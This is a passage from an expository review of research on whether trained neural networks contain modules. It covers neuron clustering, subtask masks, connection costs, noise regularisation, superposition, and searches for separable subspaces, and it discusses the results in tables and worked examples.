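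The same researchers measured C in Pythia-70m, a small open language model, before any fine-tuning:

| Number of groups | C | Chance (1/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.601 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.211 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| 8 | 0.120 | 0.125 |

With more than two groups, C is within about 0.01 of chance, and usually just below it. It is unclear whether a clustering algorithm chose these groups or whether they were the arbitrary equal blocks that Golechha and colleagues used in their later experiments. Arbitrary blocks should score close to 1/k in any network, so if these groups were arbitrary, the scores would be little evidence of what a search could find.

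### Whether the groups did anything distinctive

Weak separation would matter less if each group still had a clear function, which Hod and colleagues tested in the second 2021 study. The table below covers each group's importance and two of their measures of coherence: how unevenly ablating the group affects the classes, and how strongly a single image can activate the whole group.

Results for the three smaller types of network are averages over five trained copies. Each range covers four clustering methods (by weights or activations, for the whole network or layer by layer). The value expected by chance is 0.98 for the Fisher statistic, which reflects unusually high-ranking groups, and 1 for the effect measure, which reflects the typical group.

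| Network and dataset | Importance: Fisher statistic | Importance: effect | Class differences: effect | Response to one image: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.46–2.13 | 0.88–1.12 | 0.65–0.70 | 1.00–1.03 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.10–1.73 | 0.81–1.08 | 0.53–0.64 | 0.93–1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15–1.56 | 0.68–0.96 | 0.41–0.70 | 0.87–1.38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 1.06–1.21 | 0.79–0.88 | 1.04–1.08 |
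| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1.05–1.10 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.29–1.42 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.96–0.98 | not tested |

The Fisher statistic for importance was above chance in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, so clustering finds more highly important groups than random selection would. But the effect measure was above 1 in only seven of the 20 combinations, four of them for VGG-16.

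The two measures can diverge, as they did for VGG on CIFAR-10. When Hod and colleagues clustered the whole network by its weights, the Fisher statistic was 1.50 and the effect measure was 0.68, which corresponds to a group about half as important as its random counterparts. Apparently the method found a few groups that were very important to the network and many that could be removed with little effect.

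The results on classes were worse. In all 20 combinations, ablating a typical group affected the classes more evenly than ablating a random group did. This rules out only the simplest kind of specialization, in which modules correspond to the network's output classes, such as trucks or cats. A group could still specialize in detecting fur, for example, which would matter for cats, dogs and horses alike.

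Hod and colleagues found better evidence of coherence when they generated an image to excite a whole group. The effect measure was above 1 for most networks, usually by a few hundredths. It reached 1.33 and 1.38 for VGG on CIFAR-10 with the two methods that cluster by activations, which means the response was about twice as strong as for random groups. These results are partly circular, because clustering by activations groups neurons that respond to the same images, so it's not surprising that one image can excite them all. Clustering by weights avoids this problem, but the effect measure reached only 1.10, which means the response was roughly 20% stronger than for random groups.

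The researchers interpret these results as evidence that the groups tend to perform coherent subtasks that are not specific to a class, which seems fair for some of the groups. The researchers found no clear advantage for any of the four clustering methods, although clustering by activations uses information about the network's behaviour that the weights alone do not provide.

### Neurons with similar behaviour

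Lange and colleagues used the eight similarity measures described earlier to look for groups of neurons that behave alike. They trained 270 networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and varied the strength of dropout and of the L1 and L2 penalties. They kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy and compared them with 500 untrained networks.

Before the experiments, they predicted that dropout would lower Newman's modularity, Q, an L2 penalty would barely change it, an L1 penalty would raise it, and the eight measures would give similar results. All four predictions were wrong to some degree. Dropout raised Q far more than either penalty, especially for the upstream measures, which concern how neurons respond to inputs. The L2 penalty also raised Q, and the L1 penalty had a surprisingly weak effect.

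The increase with dropout came from neurons within each group becoming more alike. The number of groups hardly changed and rarely exceeded six in a layer of 64 neurons. Lange and colleagues concluded that dropout turns neurons into near-copies, perhaps so the next layer still gets the same information when one of them is off. They suggest this may also explain why dropout lowered the n-cut for Filan and colleagues. If so, some of the best separation scores on record reflect duplication, as in the digit-adding network whose two halves both computed the whole sum.

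A more basic problem is that the measures disagree. For each layer, Lange and colleagues compared the groups that the eight measures produced. The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, and so did the downstream measures, which concern how neurons affect the output. But the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream groups. Each comparison was within one layer of one network, so only the choice of measure could explain the difference.

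Untrained networks also had this split, and training reduced it slightly, so training was not its main cause. But the upstream measures agreed with one another only after training. It therefore makes little sense to talk about *the* modules of a layer without specifying what its neurons should have in common.

MNIST may also be a poor dataset for finding modules. Lange and colleagues admit that digit recognition may not have a meaningful modular solution, and others have built datasets with separable tasks for this reason.

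### InnerSightNet

Lan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reported much finer groups in *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community*, using a method called InnerSightNet. It extends the connection-based approach of Watanabe and colleagues by treating positive and negative connections separately. For each layer, it tries every number of groups from 1 to 20 and keeps the one with the highest score. The score combines similarity of connections, similarity of sensitivity to inputs and consistency of outputs. They call it Q, but it is not Newman's Q.

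For a network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons trained on MNIST, the method chose 14, 15 and 10 groups. The groups averaged nine neurons in the first layer and only three or four in the others. Some had fairly specific effects. Ablating one group in the first layer lowered accuracy on the digit 3 by about 33%, and on 1 and 2 by 5–6%. Ablating a group in the second layer lowered accuracy on 0 by about 16%.

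Lan and colleagues also assign functions to some of the groups, with mixed success. The group that matters most for 0 plausibly detects closed curves, especially since its neurons were sensitive to the edges of such shapes. They also conclude that another group in the second layer detects vertical lines, because ablating it reduced performance most on 1, 2 and 3. But the drops were only between 3% and 5%, and a 3 has no vertical line. They explain that its two arcs are aligned vertically, but with explanations this flexible, one could find a common feature in almost any set of digits.

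The method found much less structure in a convolutional network that distinguishes cats from dogs. It divided layers of 32, 64 and 128 channels into three, three and four groups, and in each layer the largest group contained well over half the channels. The network's accuracy was 98.7%, and ablating any single group left it at 94.2% or higher. Ablating two groups together in the second layer lowered it to 69.9%, and ablating three in the third layer lowered it to 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

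These groups seem to do overlapping work, so that any of them can partly make up for the loss of another. Lan and colleagues describe them as complementary, but removing one should have done more damage if each had a distinct and necessary job. The main comparisons are also with other clustering methods, not with random groups of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the choice of groups and how much from the number of channels removed.

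Those comparisons concern which channels the network can do without. The network had 93.6% accuracy with 70 of its 224 channels when they were selected with InnerSightNet. It needed 81 channels for 93.5% with the method of Hod and colleagues, and 105 for 94.2% with that of Filan and colleagues. The channels a network needs do not necessarily form modules, though identifying them may be a useful way to shrink the network.

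### Scoring the results

The weights in trained networks are often arranged non-randomly, a result that has held across several architectures, but the groups are only weakly separated. Studying a group on its own requires most of its connection weight to stay inside the group. When networks were divided into 12 groups, few met this requirement, and those that did, such as ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, would have met it about as well or better with their weights shuffled.

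Clustering has found partial specialization in trained networks. Some groups matter more than random ones, and some contain neurons that respond to related features, but the evidence for the typical group is weaker. The MNIST results for InnerSightNet come closest to a double dissociation, with one group mattering most for the digit 3 and another for 0. A full double dissociation would also require each ablation to spare the other digit and do more specific damage than removing random neurons. The evidence justifies studying particular groups more closely, but not labeling all the parts of a network.

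**Composition is almost untested.** The measures that Hod and colleagues used do not address it. The most direct attempt was an exploratory experiment in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*. The researchers divided one Fashion-MNIST network into ten clusters, split these by layer, and ablated the important pieces in pairs. Suppose an early piece X and a later piece Y both matter when ablated alone. If ablating X does no further harm once Y is gone, the researchers conjectured that all of X's information passes through Y. If instead ablating Y does no further harm once X is gone, everything useful that reaches Y presumably comes from X.

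They used these results to map which pieces depend on which. In one cluster, the pieces in different layers seemed to pass information to each other, as one would expect of a real module. This is the right kind of evidence for composition, but it comes from a single network, and nobody knows what the parts on the map do. The researchers warned that their paper "provides almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'".

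## The view that training rarely produces separate modules

Clustering may find little modular structure because trained networks contain little of it. In ordinary training, the loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it does not penalise connections between groups of neurons that could have stayed separate, even when the task has obvious parts.

Suppose a network must pass two numbers, a and b, through two hidden neurons and output both unchanged. In a modular solution, one neuron holds a and the other holds b. In a mixed solution, the neurons hold (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and the output layer adds and subtracts these to recover a and b. If we ignore for now the step that sets negative values to zero, the two networks give identical outputs. The L2 penalty is also the same, because the squared weights add up to 4 in both. Any other rotation of the two hidden values works equally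 well, and only a few rotations keep a and b in separate neurons.

Modular solutions are even rarer in larger networks. Two adjacent layers of 256 neurons have 65,536 weights between them. For the layers to split into 16 equal, separate groups, 61,440 of these weights must be near zero, which is unlikely to happen by accident during training.

Mixing modules may even improve a network's performance. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* describes simulations of evolution, which randomly change networks and keep those that best meet a goal. When the goal stays constant, even a network that starts out modular quickly gains connections that make it less modular and better at its task.

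### Learning a mask for each subtask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, reversed the usual order of clustering research. They chose a subtask first and then searched for the part of the network that performs it. They looked for individual weights because two calculations can pass through the same neuron and still use different weights. The method has five steps:

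1. Train the network on the full task and freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9.
3. Sample masks from these probabilities, with each weight either kept or set to zero, and run the masked network on the subtask alone.
4. Adjust the probabilities to reduce the subtask's loss plus a penalty for keeping weights.
5. Keep the weights whose final probability exceeds 0.5.

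The masks are binary because intermediate values would rescale the weights, which could give the network a function it had not learned. The researchers also inverted each mask, deleting the weights it had kept, to see what the rest of the network could still do.

They tested networks for **specialization**, which here means using different weights for very different functions, and **reuse**, which means using the same weights for the same function wherever it occurs.

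In the specialization experiment, networks had to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits), using the same input and output neurons for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which partly explains the low overlap. With the mask for one operation, the feedforward network tended to perform that operation even when the input requested the other. An LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several steps, tended to give invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably less separate.

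In the reuse experiment, networks had to compute a + b and c + d, again modulo 100, with separate input and output neurons for each sum. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, so a single adder could have served both. The researchers then removed the weights that each sum needed:

| Weights removed | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
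| Those used for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those used for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

This is a double dissociation, but both parts do addition. The networks had learned it twice, so they would pass a strict test of specialization without having a general adder that other calculations could use.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks have trouble moving information around. To use the same adder for a + b and c + d, a network must deliver both pairs of numbers in the same format, then send the two sums to different places. It can move the numbers only through weights, which usually change them as well.

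A harder test used a sequence of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. A new first layer could undo the scrambling, so the network could reuse all its later layers. The researchers reset the first layer for every task to make this easier, but the tasks still shared few weights until the network ran out of unused ones. The tasks shared many more weights in the later layers when the researchers set the starting probabilities to favour weights already in use, which showed that sharing was possible but that ordinary training didn't favour it.

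They found a similar problem with SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into sequences of actions. They trained an LSTM and a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) on every kind of command, then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks did much worse on commands that combined "jump" with other words, and the LSTM's mask dropped almost half the output-layer weights for "jump". The researchers concluded that the networks had learned weights for particular combinations rather than general rules. That conclusion may be too strong, since even a network with a general rule for "twice" might need some weights only to connect "jump" to it.

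A mask that solves a subtask also doesn't prove that training built a module for it, because the search for the mask may have created the function by deleting weights. Wortsman and others have found subnetworks that perform well on a task inside a network with fixed random weights, as Golechha and colleagues mention. The inverted masks are better evidence, since deleting the weights for one sum left the other nearly intact.

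### Making connections costly

If modules are rare because connections are free, charging for connections should produce more of them. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this with simulated evolution. Small networks looked at an eight-pixel "retina" and had to decide whether both its left and right halves contained an object. In 50 trials, the researchers selected networks for accuracy alone. In 50 others, they also selected for low connection cost, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. These were the results after 25,000 generations:

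| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Newman's modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with neurons that perfectly solve each half | 0% | 39% |
| Accuracy of the median network | 98% | 100% |

The modular networks also adapted faster when the question changed from "both halves" to "either half". They typically needed three generations to reach perfect accuracy, compared with 65 for networks selected for accuracy alone.

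Clune and colleagues then searched for the most accurate network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks at every level of modularity, so selecting for accuracy does not favor modular networks. The perfectly accurate networks with the lowest connection cost were modular.

Connection costs also raised Q on a problem with no separable parts, in which the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on. The increase was smaller than on the retina problem, but as with the networks that memorized noise, separation occurred even though the task had no subtasks.

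*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) reports the most relevant result for composite partitions. Its simulated networks did not evolve a hierarchy without a connection cost, even when the task was hierarchical. Adding the cost led them to evolve both modularity and hierarchy, and to perform better. If gradient descent behaves similarly, researchers shouldn't expect an ordinary network to have nested modules just because its task has nested parts.

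It's unclear whether gradient descent behaves similarly. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) reports that higher connection costs also led to more modular designs for communication networks on computer chips, but that work again used evolution. Clune and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a penalty on connection length made a learning network more modular, but others failed to reproduce this with different learning algorithms.

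### Changing the goal

Another way to encourage modules is to keep changing the task while its subproblems stay the same. Kashtan and Alon reported in 2005 that this produced modular networks in simulated evolution. In the retina task, for example, the goal might alternate between detecting objects in both halves and detecting one in either half. A network with a separate detector for each half only has to change how it combines their outputs. According to Kashtan and Alon, repeated changes seem to move the population to a region where good networks for each goal lie close together, and the networks in this region seem to be modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a simple version of the process that can be solved mathematically, and offers a possible explanation for why changing goals can speed up evolution.

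Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Clune and colleagues found it on the retina problem, but it was strong only when the goal changed often enough. Changing goals produced at most about as much modularity as connection costs did with a fixed goal, and combining the two produced more than either alone.

An informal 2022 attempt to repeat the original neural-network experiment, with a simpler rule for choosing parents, produced only non-modular networks, whether or not the goal changed. One possible reason is that constantly switching between the same two goals can favour networks that happen to be good at that particular switch. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports another failure, in which alternating the target didn't make simulated gene networks more modular under any combination of settings. Changing goals may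 encourage modules, but apparently not reliably.

### Noise that grows with activity

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with gradient descent, so their results bear more directly on modern networks. They added noise to each hidden neuron's activation h, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. The idea comes from the brain, where a neuron's activity varies more when it fires faster. With α = 0, the noise has the same variance for every neuron. With α = 1, it resembles Poisson noise, whose variance equals its mean. With α = 2, its typical size is proportional to the activation.

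The networks had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and had to learn four unrelated functions, each of a single input. A modular solution would have four separate streams. Spectral clustering found these streams with α = 1 and α = 2, but not with α = 0 or without noise. A linear network, whose neurons only add up their weighted inputs, did not develop modules even with α = 2.

To explain this, Qian and colleagues calculated how much error the noise adds to the output of a network with one hidden layer:

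extra loss = σ² × (sum over outgoing connections of w²|h|^α)

σ sets the strength of the noise, w is a connection's weight, and h is the activation of the neuron that sends the signal. When α = 0, the formula no longer depends on the activations and becomes an ordinary L2 penalty, which doesn't favour separate streams.

The earlier network that passes on a and b shows how larger values of α can change this. With α = 2, a = 7 and b = 5, the sum for the modular network is 7² + 5² = 74. In the mixed network, the hidden neurons hold 12/√2 and 2/√2, so the sum is 72 + 2, which is also 74. The sum therefore favors neither arrangement if the network is linear. But if the hidden neurons set negative totals to zero, the mixed network loses information whenever b is larger than a. Adding a constant to the second neuron can prevent this. If both numbers lie between 0 and 9, the smallest constant that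 always works is 9/√2. The second neuron then holds 11/√2, and the sum rises to 132.5, compared with 74 for the modular network.

Qian and colleagues obtained the same four streams without noise by adding this sum over all layers to the loss. A penalty on activity alone also produced separate streams, but it left some neurons permanently inactive. Activation functions that level off at high values, such as the sigmoid, made the networks less modular.

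Dropout also made the networks more modular. The researchers explain that switching off neurons at random adds noise whose variance grows with the square of the activation. This may be another reason dropout improved separation in earlier studies, besides the near-duplicate neurons that Lange and colleagues reported. The explanation for L2 fits those studies less well, since an L2 penalty raised Q in the networks of Lange and colleagues.

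Qian and colleagues also tried tasks whose parts were not completely independent. In one version, the network had to mix two inputs before applying the four functions, and in another it had to mix two of the results afterwards. With the new penalty, the first network did the mixing in its first layer and the second in its last, while all other layers kept four separate streams. This is modest evidence of composition, because each network performed different steps in the right order and confined the mixing to one layer.

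But the amount of data needed for modules to emerge grew exponentially with the number of independent parts. To learn that an output doesn't depend on a certain input, a network needs examples that are nearly identical except for that input. If one part needs ten examples, covering every combination takes roughly 10⁴ examples for four parts and 10⁸ for eight. The tasks were also small and artificial, with parts chosen in advance. A photograph can't be split into a few independent inputs, so even the right penalty might not produce clean modules in an image classifier.

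### Would modules use up capacity?

Mixing may also give a network more room for features, the properties of the input that it represents. A feature can be a direction in a layer's activations. A layer of n neurons has only n exactly perpendicular directions but can have far more that are nearly perpendicular, and features in those directions interfere with one another only slightly. Golechha and colleagues argue from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about fitting many points into fewer dimensions, that the number of such directions grows exponentially with n. If each feature must stay within one of k equal blocks, the exponent shrinks:

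- whole layer: about e^(ε²n/8) directions
- k separate blocks: about k × e^(ε²n/(8k)) directions

The number ε sets how far the directions may be from perpendicular. With 1,024 neurons and ε = 0.5, the whole layer has room for about 80 trillion directions, but splitting it into four blocks reduces the total to about 12,000. Modules would therefore severely limit a network that needs a great many features.

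This argument works only if features stay inside the blocks. A later layer that combines the blocks can use directions that span them, even if the weights of an earlier layer divide perfectly. The formula is also of little use for small layers. For 256 neurons in four blocks, it gives about 30 directions, although such a layer always has 256 exactly perpendicular ones.

How much a network loses by being split into modules also depends on the task. Golechha and colleagues trained a small transformer to do modular addition with completely separate blocks in every component, and it still solved the task. When they trained a version of the language model Gemma to be modular, it did worse on chemistry questions than the ordinary version, but too little room for features is only one possible reason. Limited capacity probably explains the lack of modules better in language models than in networks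 that sort small pictures into ten classes.

Golechha and colleagues make a second capacity argument, which seems to be wrong. It concerns networks whose neurons set negative totals to zero, so that each neuron is either on or off for a given input. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the whole network acts as one linear function. Each pattern therefore corresponds to a region of the input space, and n neurons allow at most 2ⁿ patterns. For a layer divided into blocks, Golechha and colleagues add the blocks' patterns:

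2^(n₁) + 2^(n₂) + … + 2^(nₖ)

They conclude that a modular network has far fewer possible regions. (They multiply both totals by the number of patterns in the previous layer, which doesn't affect the comparison.) But any pattern in one block can occur with any pattern in another, so the blocks' pattern counts should be multiplied together, which gives 2ⁿ, the same limit as before.

A single layer of four neurons with two inputs, x and y, is enough to check this. Suppose two neurons depend only on x and switch on at x = 1 and x = 2, while the other two do the same for y. Their boundaries are two vertical and two horizontal lines, which divide the plane into nine regions. Adding the two pairs' on-off patterns gives a limit of 2² + 2² = 8, which is too low. Four lines at arbitrary angles can make 11 regions, so modularity reduces the number here from 11 to 9, which is far from an exponential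 loss.

### Reasons to doubt that modules are absent

Ordinary training does raise separation slightly above that of an untrained network. It also often includes pressures that could favour modules, such as dropout. Qian and colleagues cite earlier work in which feedforward networks trained on several tasks became more modular as they improved. The results for simulated evolution come from tiny networks, and nobody knows how well they apply to networks with millions of weights.

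Failing to find modules is also weak evidence that none exist when the search method may be detecting the wrong thing. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class of image left out at a time, so that the masks would remove weights needed only for that class. The masked networks became much worse at recognizing the missing class and only slightly worse at the others. Without the weights specific to airplanes, for instance, they tended to mistake airplanes for birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

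Hod and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for groups of neurons on the same dataset. Ablating a typical group affected the classes more evenly than ablating a random group. The networks and methods differed, so the results are only loosely comparable. But a network could have weights that matter for only one class even if all its neurons matter for several, and a search for groups of neurons would miss those weights.

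## The view that modules exist but are not groups of neurons

A network can keep two calculations apart while spreading both of them over the same neurons. The earlier network that passes on two numbers, a and b, is the simplest case. In its modular version, the weights from the inputs to the hidden neurons form the identity matrix:

| | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | 1 | 0 |
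| Second hidden neuron | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an analyst groups input a with the first hidden neuron and input b with the second. All the squared weight lies inside the groups, so the within-group weight share, C, is 1. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees gives these weights instead:

| | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | 1/√2 | −1/√2 |
| Second hidden neuron | 1/√2 | 1/√2 |

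Every squared weight is now one half. Half the squared weight lies inside the groups however the analyst pairs the inputs with the hidden neurons, so C falls to 0.5, the chance value for two groups. The n-cut rises from 0 to 1, which is also about the value for random groups.

The two calculations are still independent. A change in a moves the hidden activations along the direction (1, 1), and a change in b moves them along (−1, 1), which is perpendicular to it. For a = 7 and b = 5, the hidden activations are 2/√2 and 12/√2. Removing everything along (1, 1) makes the network output 0 and 5, and removing everything along (−1, 1) makes it output 7 and 0. This is a perfect double dissociation, but ablating neurons does not reveal it. Without the first neuron the network outputs 6 and 6, and without the second it outputs 1 and −1.

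The same could happen on a larger scale. One function might occupy 20 directions in a layer of 256 neurons and another function 20 perpendicular ones, with every neuron taking part in both. This layer could score no better on measures of neuron partitions than a layer without structure. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* described trained networks as monolithic based on the wiring between neurons, but a network with monolithic wiring could still have separate functions.

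### When the neurons' own axes matter

When the hidden neurons only add up their weighted inputs, ordinary training does little to favor the version with one number per neuron. Something similar is true of a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, because the model does not apply a nonlinear function to each of the stream's entries separately.

In most hidden layers, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own total, so rotation can change what the layer can compute. If the neurons set negative totals to zero, the rotated network loses information, though adding a constant can prevent this. A constant does not help if the network must replace negative values of a and b with zero, because two such neurons can do this only if one receives a and the other receives b.

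The argument from rotation is therefore strongest for linear layers, and elsewhere it depends on the shape of the activation function. The tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1, is almost a straight line near zero. For example, tanh(0.1) is about 0.0997. Neurons that stay in this range can share tasks with little loss. This fits the results of Qian and colleagues, who looked for modules made of neurons and found that activation functions that level off made networks less modular.

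### More features than neurons

An analyst who knew the right rotation could undo it and get back to one function per neuron. Superposition is harder to deal with. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as the hypothesis that models encode more features than their hidden layers have dimensions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that the features then cannot match up one-to-one with perpendicular directions.

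A small example has three features in two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads each feature by measuring the activations along its direction and setting negative results to zero. If only one feature is present, with a strength of 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become zero. If two features are present at that strength, they interfere and each reading is only 0.5. This seldom happens when features are rare. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair occurs together in one input out of 10,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference.

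No partition of these two neurons separates the three features. Ablating the first neuron deletes feature 1 and weakens the other two by a quarter. Ablating the second leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 impossible to tell apart. Rotating the layer does not help, because the layer has only two perpendicular directions for three features. Removing exactly the direction of feature 1 still weakens the other two, so superposition can also prevent a clean division into subspaces.

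*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) suggests thinking of a trained network as a compressed version of a larger, hypothetical one in which each neuron represents one concept. The larger network might divide neatly into modules. In the real network, each neuron would hold pieces of several modules, but a partition would still have to assign that neuron to one group.

The best evidence for superposition comes from small networks built to study it. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), such networks developed polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, as well as neurons with a single clear meaning. Real networks also have both kinds. In the image classifier InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, and in transformer language models, neurons in the first feed-forward layer are often extremely polysemantic. But neurons would also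 be polysemantic if a layer's features were merely rotated relative to its neurons, so polysemantic neurons alone do not prove that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

Superposition and separate functions can also coexist. An image classifier might represent hundreds of artistic styles as overlapping directions in one subspace, and represent objects in another subspace. An analyst could remove all the style information at once without being able to isolate any single style. Saha and colleagues make this distinction because they want to know whether whole functions can be disrupted separately, not whether each feature has its own direction.

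### Searching for subspaces

To find out, Saha and colleagues take the activations h of one layer, multiply them by a square matrix Q, and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The first block should carry function A and the second function B. The remaining block holds everything else. They compare three kinds of matrix:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a group of neurons.
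- An orthogonal matrix rotates the activations, so each block is a subspace perpendicular to the others.
- An invertible matrix may also stretch and skew the activations, so the subspaces need not be perpendicular in the original layer. The researchers limit how unevenly it can stretch them.

Every permutation matrix is orthogonal, and every orthogonal matrix is invertible. The most restricted kind of matrix that separates two functions therefore indicates how the network arranges them.

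The researchers score a separation with a double dissociation index. For each function, they measure the fall in accuracy when they ablate its own block (the selective drop) and when they ablate the other function's block (the collateral drop):

index = smaller selective drop − larger collateral drop

They replace negative results with zero. Suppose ablating block A lowers accuracy on task A by 60 percentage points and on task B by 10, while ablating block B lowers accuracy on task B by 50 points and on task A by 5. The index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

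The first test used recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps and feed their hidden activations back into themselves. Each network had 256 hidden neurons and learned 11 tasks, all with over 95% accuracy. The main comparison was between two tasks that share no computation. One was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli is stronger.

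To find Q, the researchers attached a linear readout to each block and trained Q and the readouts together until each block held enough information for its own task. They then ran the network on new trials. At every time step they multiplied the activations by Q, set one block to zero, multiplied by the inverse of Q and let the network continue. These were the indices for networks with two activation functions, tanh and softplus (a smooth version of the function that sets negative totals to zero):

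| What each block consists of | tanh | softplus |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, chosen by how much their activity varies in each task | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Neurons, chosen by training a permutation | 0.08 | between 0.59 and 0.73 |
| Perpendicular subspaces | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Subspaces from an invertible matrix | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The tanh networks fit the rotation argument well, since groups of neurons showed almost no dissociation while subspaces of the same layer showed a clear one. In the softplus networks, groups of neurons showed nearly as clear a dissociation as subspaces did. The image classifiers in the clustering studies mostly used ReLU, which softplus approximates, so the tanh result is only weak evidence that clustering failed on those classifiers because of a rotation.

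In a second experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy information about motion and colour at the same time, and a signal told them which of the two to report. Neither groups of neurons nor perpendicular subspaces produced more than a near-zero index, whatever size the researchers tried for the blocks. Invertible matrices did produce a dissociation:

| Ablated block | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
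|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

The index for these accuracies is about 0.28, which is fairly high because guessing gives 50% accuracy and the index could not go much above 0.37. The network seems to use separate subspaces for motion and colour that are not perpendicular. However, the remaining block matters to both tasks and has 226 of the layer's 256 dimensions. The motion and colour blocks have 15 dimensions each, and making them larger hardly improved the index.

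### Could the search have created the separation?

A flexible matrix trained to separate two functions might do so even in a network that doesn't keep them apart. Saha and colleagues ran several controls for this, which are convincing on the whole. In the motion and colour networks, trained matrices had an average index of 0.26. Random matrices that stretched the activations by the same amounts averaged 0.0009, which only shows that the choice of directions matters. In a more demanding control, they trained equally flexible matrices on shuffled answers, so there was no real separation to learn, and the average index was 0.01.

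The method also correctly found no dissociation between the content of a picture of a handwritten digit and the digit's category. Separating these is impossible in principle, because anything that identifies the exact content also identifies the digit. The same method did separate the content of these pictures from their style.

The procedure still favoured high scores to some extent. Every 100 rounds of training, the researchers saved the matrix if its score on a stand-in for the index had improved, and they kept the best one. The indices for invertible matrices in the 11-task networks, 0.47 and 0.70, also match the highest values across all the block sizes and stretching limits they tried. Testing on new trials protects against only some of this selection, because the researchers apparently used the test results themselves to pick the best setting. The indices are therefore probably somewhat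 too high, but selection can hardly explain the difference between 0.47 and zero.

Two other pairs of tasks are more relevant to composite structure. Both tasks in the first pair required the network to compare two stimuli, but one also required memory because there was a delay between the stimuli. The second pair also consisted of comparison tasks, one of which required the network to ignore irrelevant stimuli as well. Even with the best settings, the index was no higher than 0.05 for either pair.

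Saha and colleagues reasonably present these failures as evidence that the method doesn't invent modules, but a composite network would fail in the same way. Suppose it had one module for comparing stimuli and another for remembering them. Ablating the comparison module would ruin both the simple comparison task and the delayed one, while ablating the memory module would ruin only the delayed one. No ablation could ruin only the simple task, so the index would be near zero even though both modules were real. The index can therefore miss functions that build on each other, although it detects functions that run side by side.

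### Content, style, grammar and meaning

For larger networks, Saha and colleagues used a different training objective. They trained Q on image classifiers with sets of three pictures: an original, the same scene in another artistic style, and a different scene in the same style. One block had to give similar representations to pictures with the same content, and the other to pictures with the same style. They trained on 640,000 stylized pictures and tested on 10,000 new ones, which combined 100 scenes with 100 styles.

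The test measured retrieval. For each picture, the researchers found its 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted how many shared its style. They divided the share in the style block by the share in the content block, and did the reverse for content. A ratio of 1 means that the blocks are equally good at finding matches. The table compares permutations with invertible matrices for Swin Base, an image transformer, and for four designs that Filan and colleagues had also clustered:

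| Model | Style: neurons | Style: subspaces | Content: neurons | Content: subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin Base | 1.1 | 16.1 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| VGG-16 | 2.1 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| VGG-19 | 1.4 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

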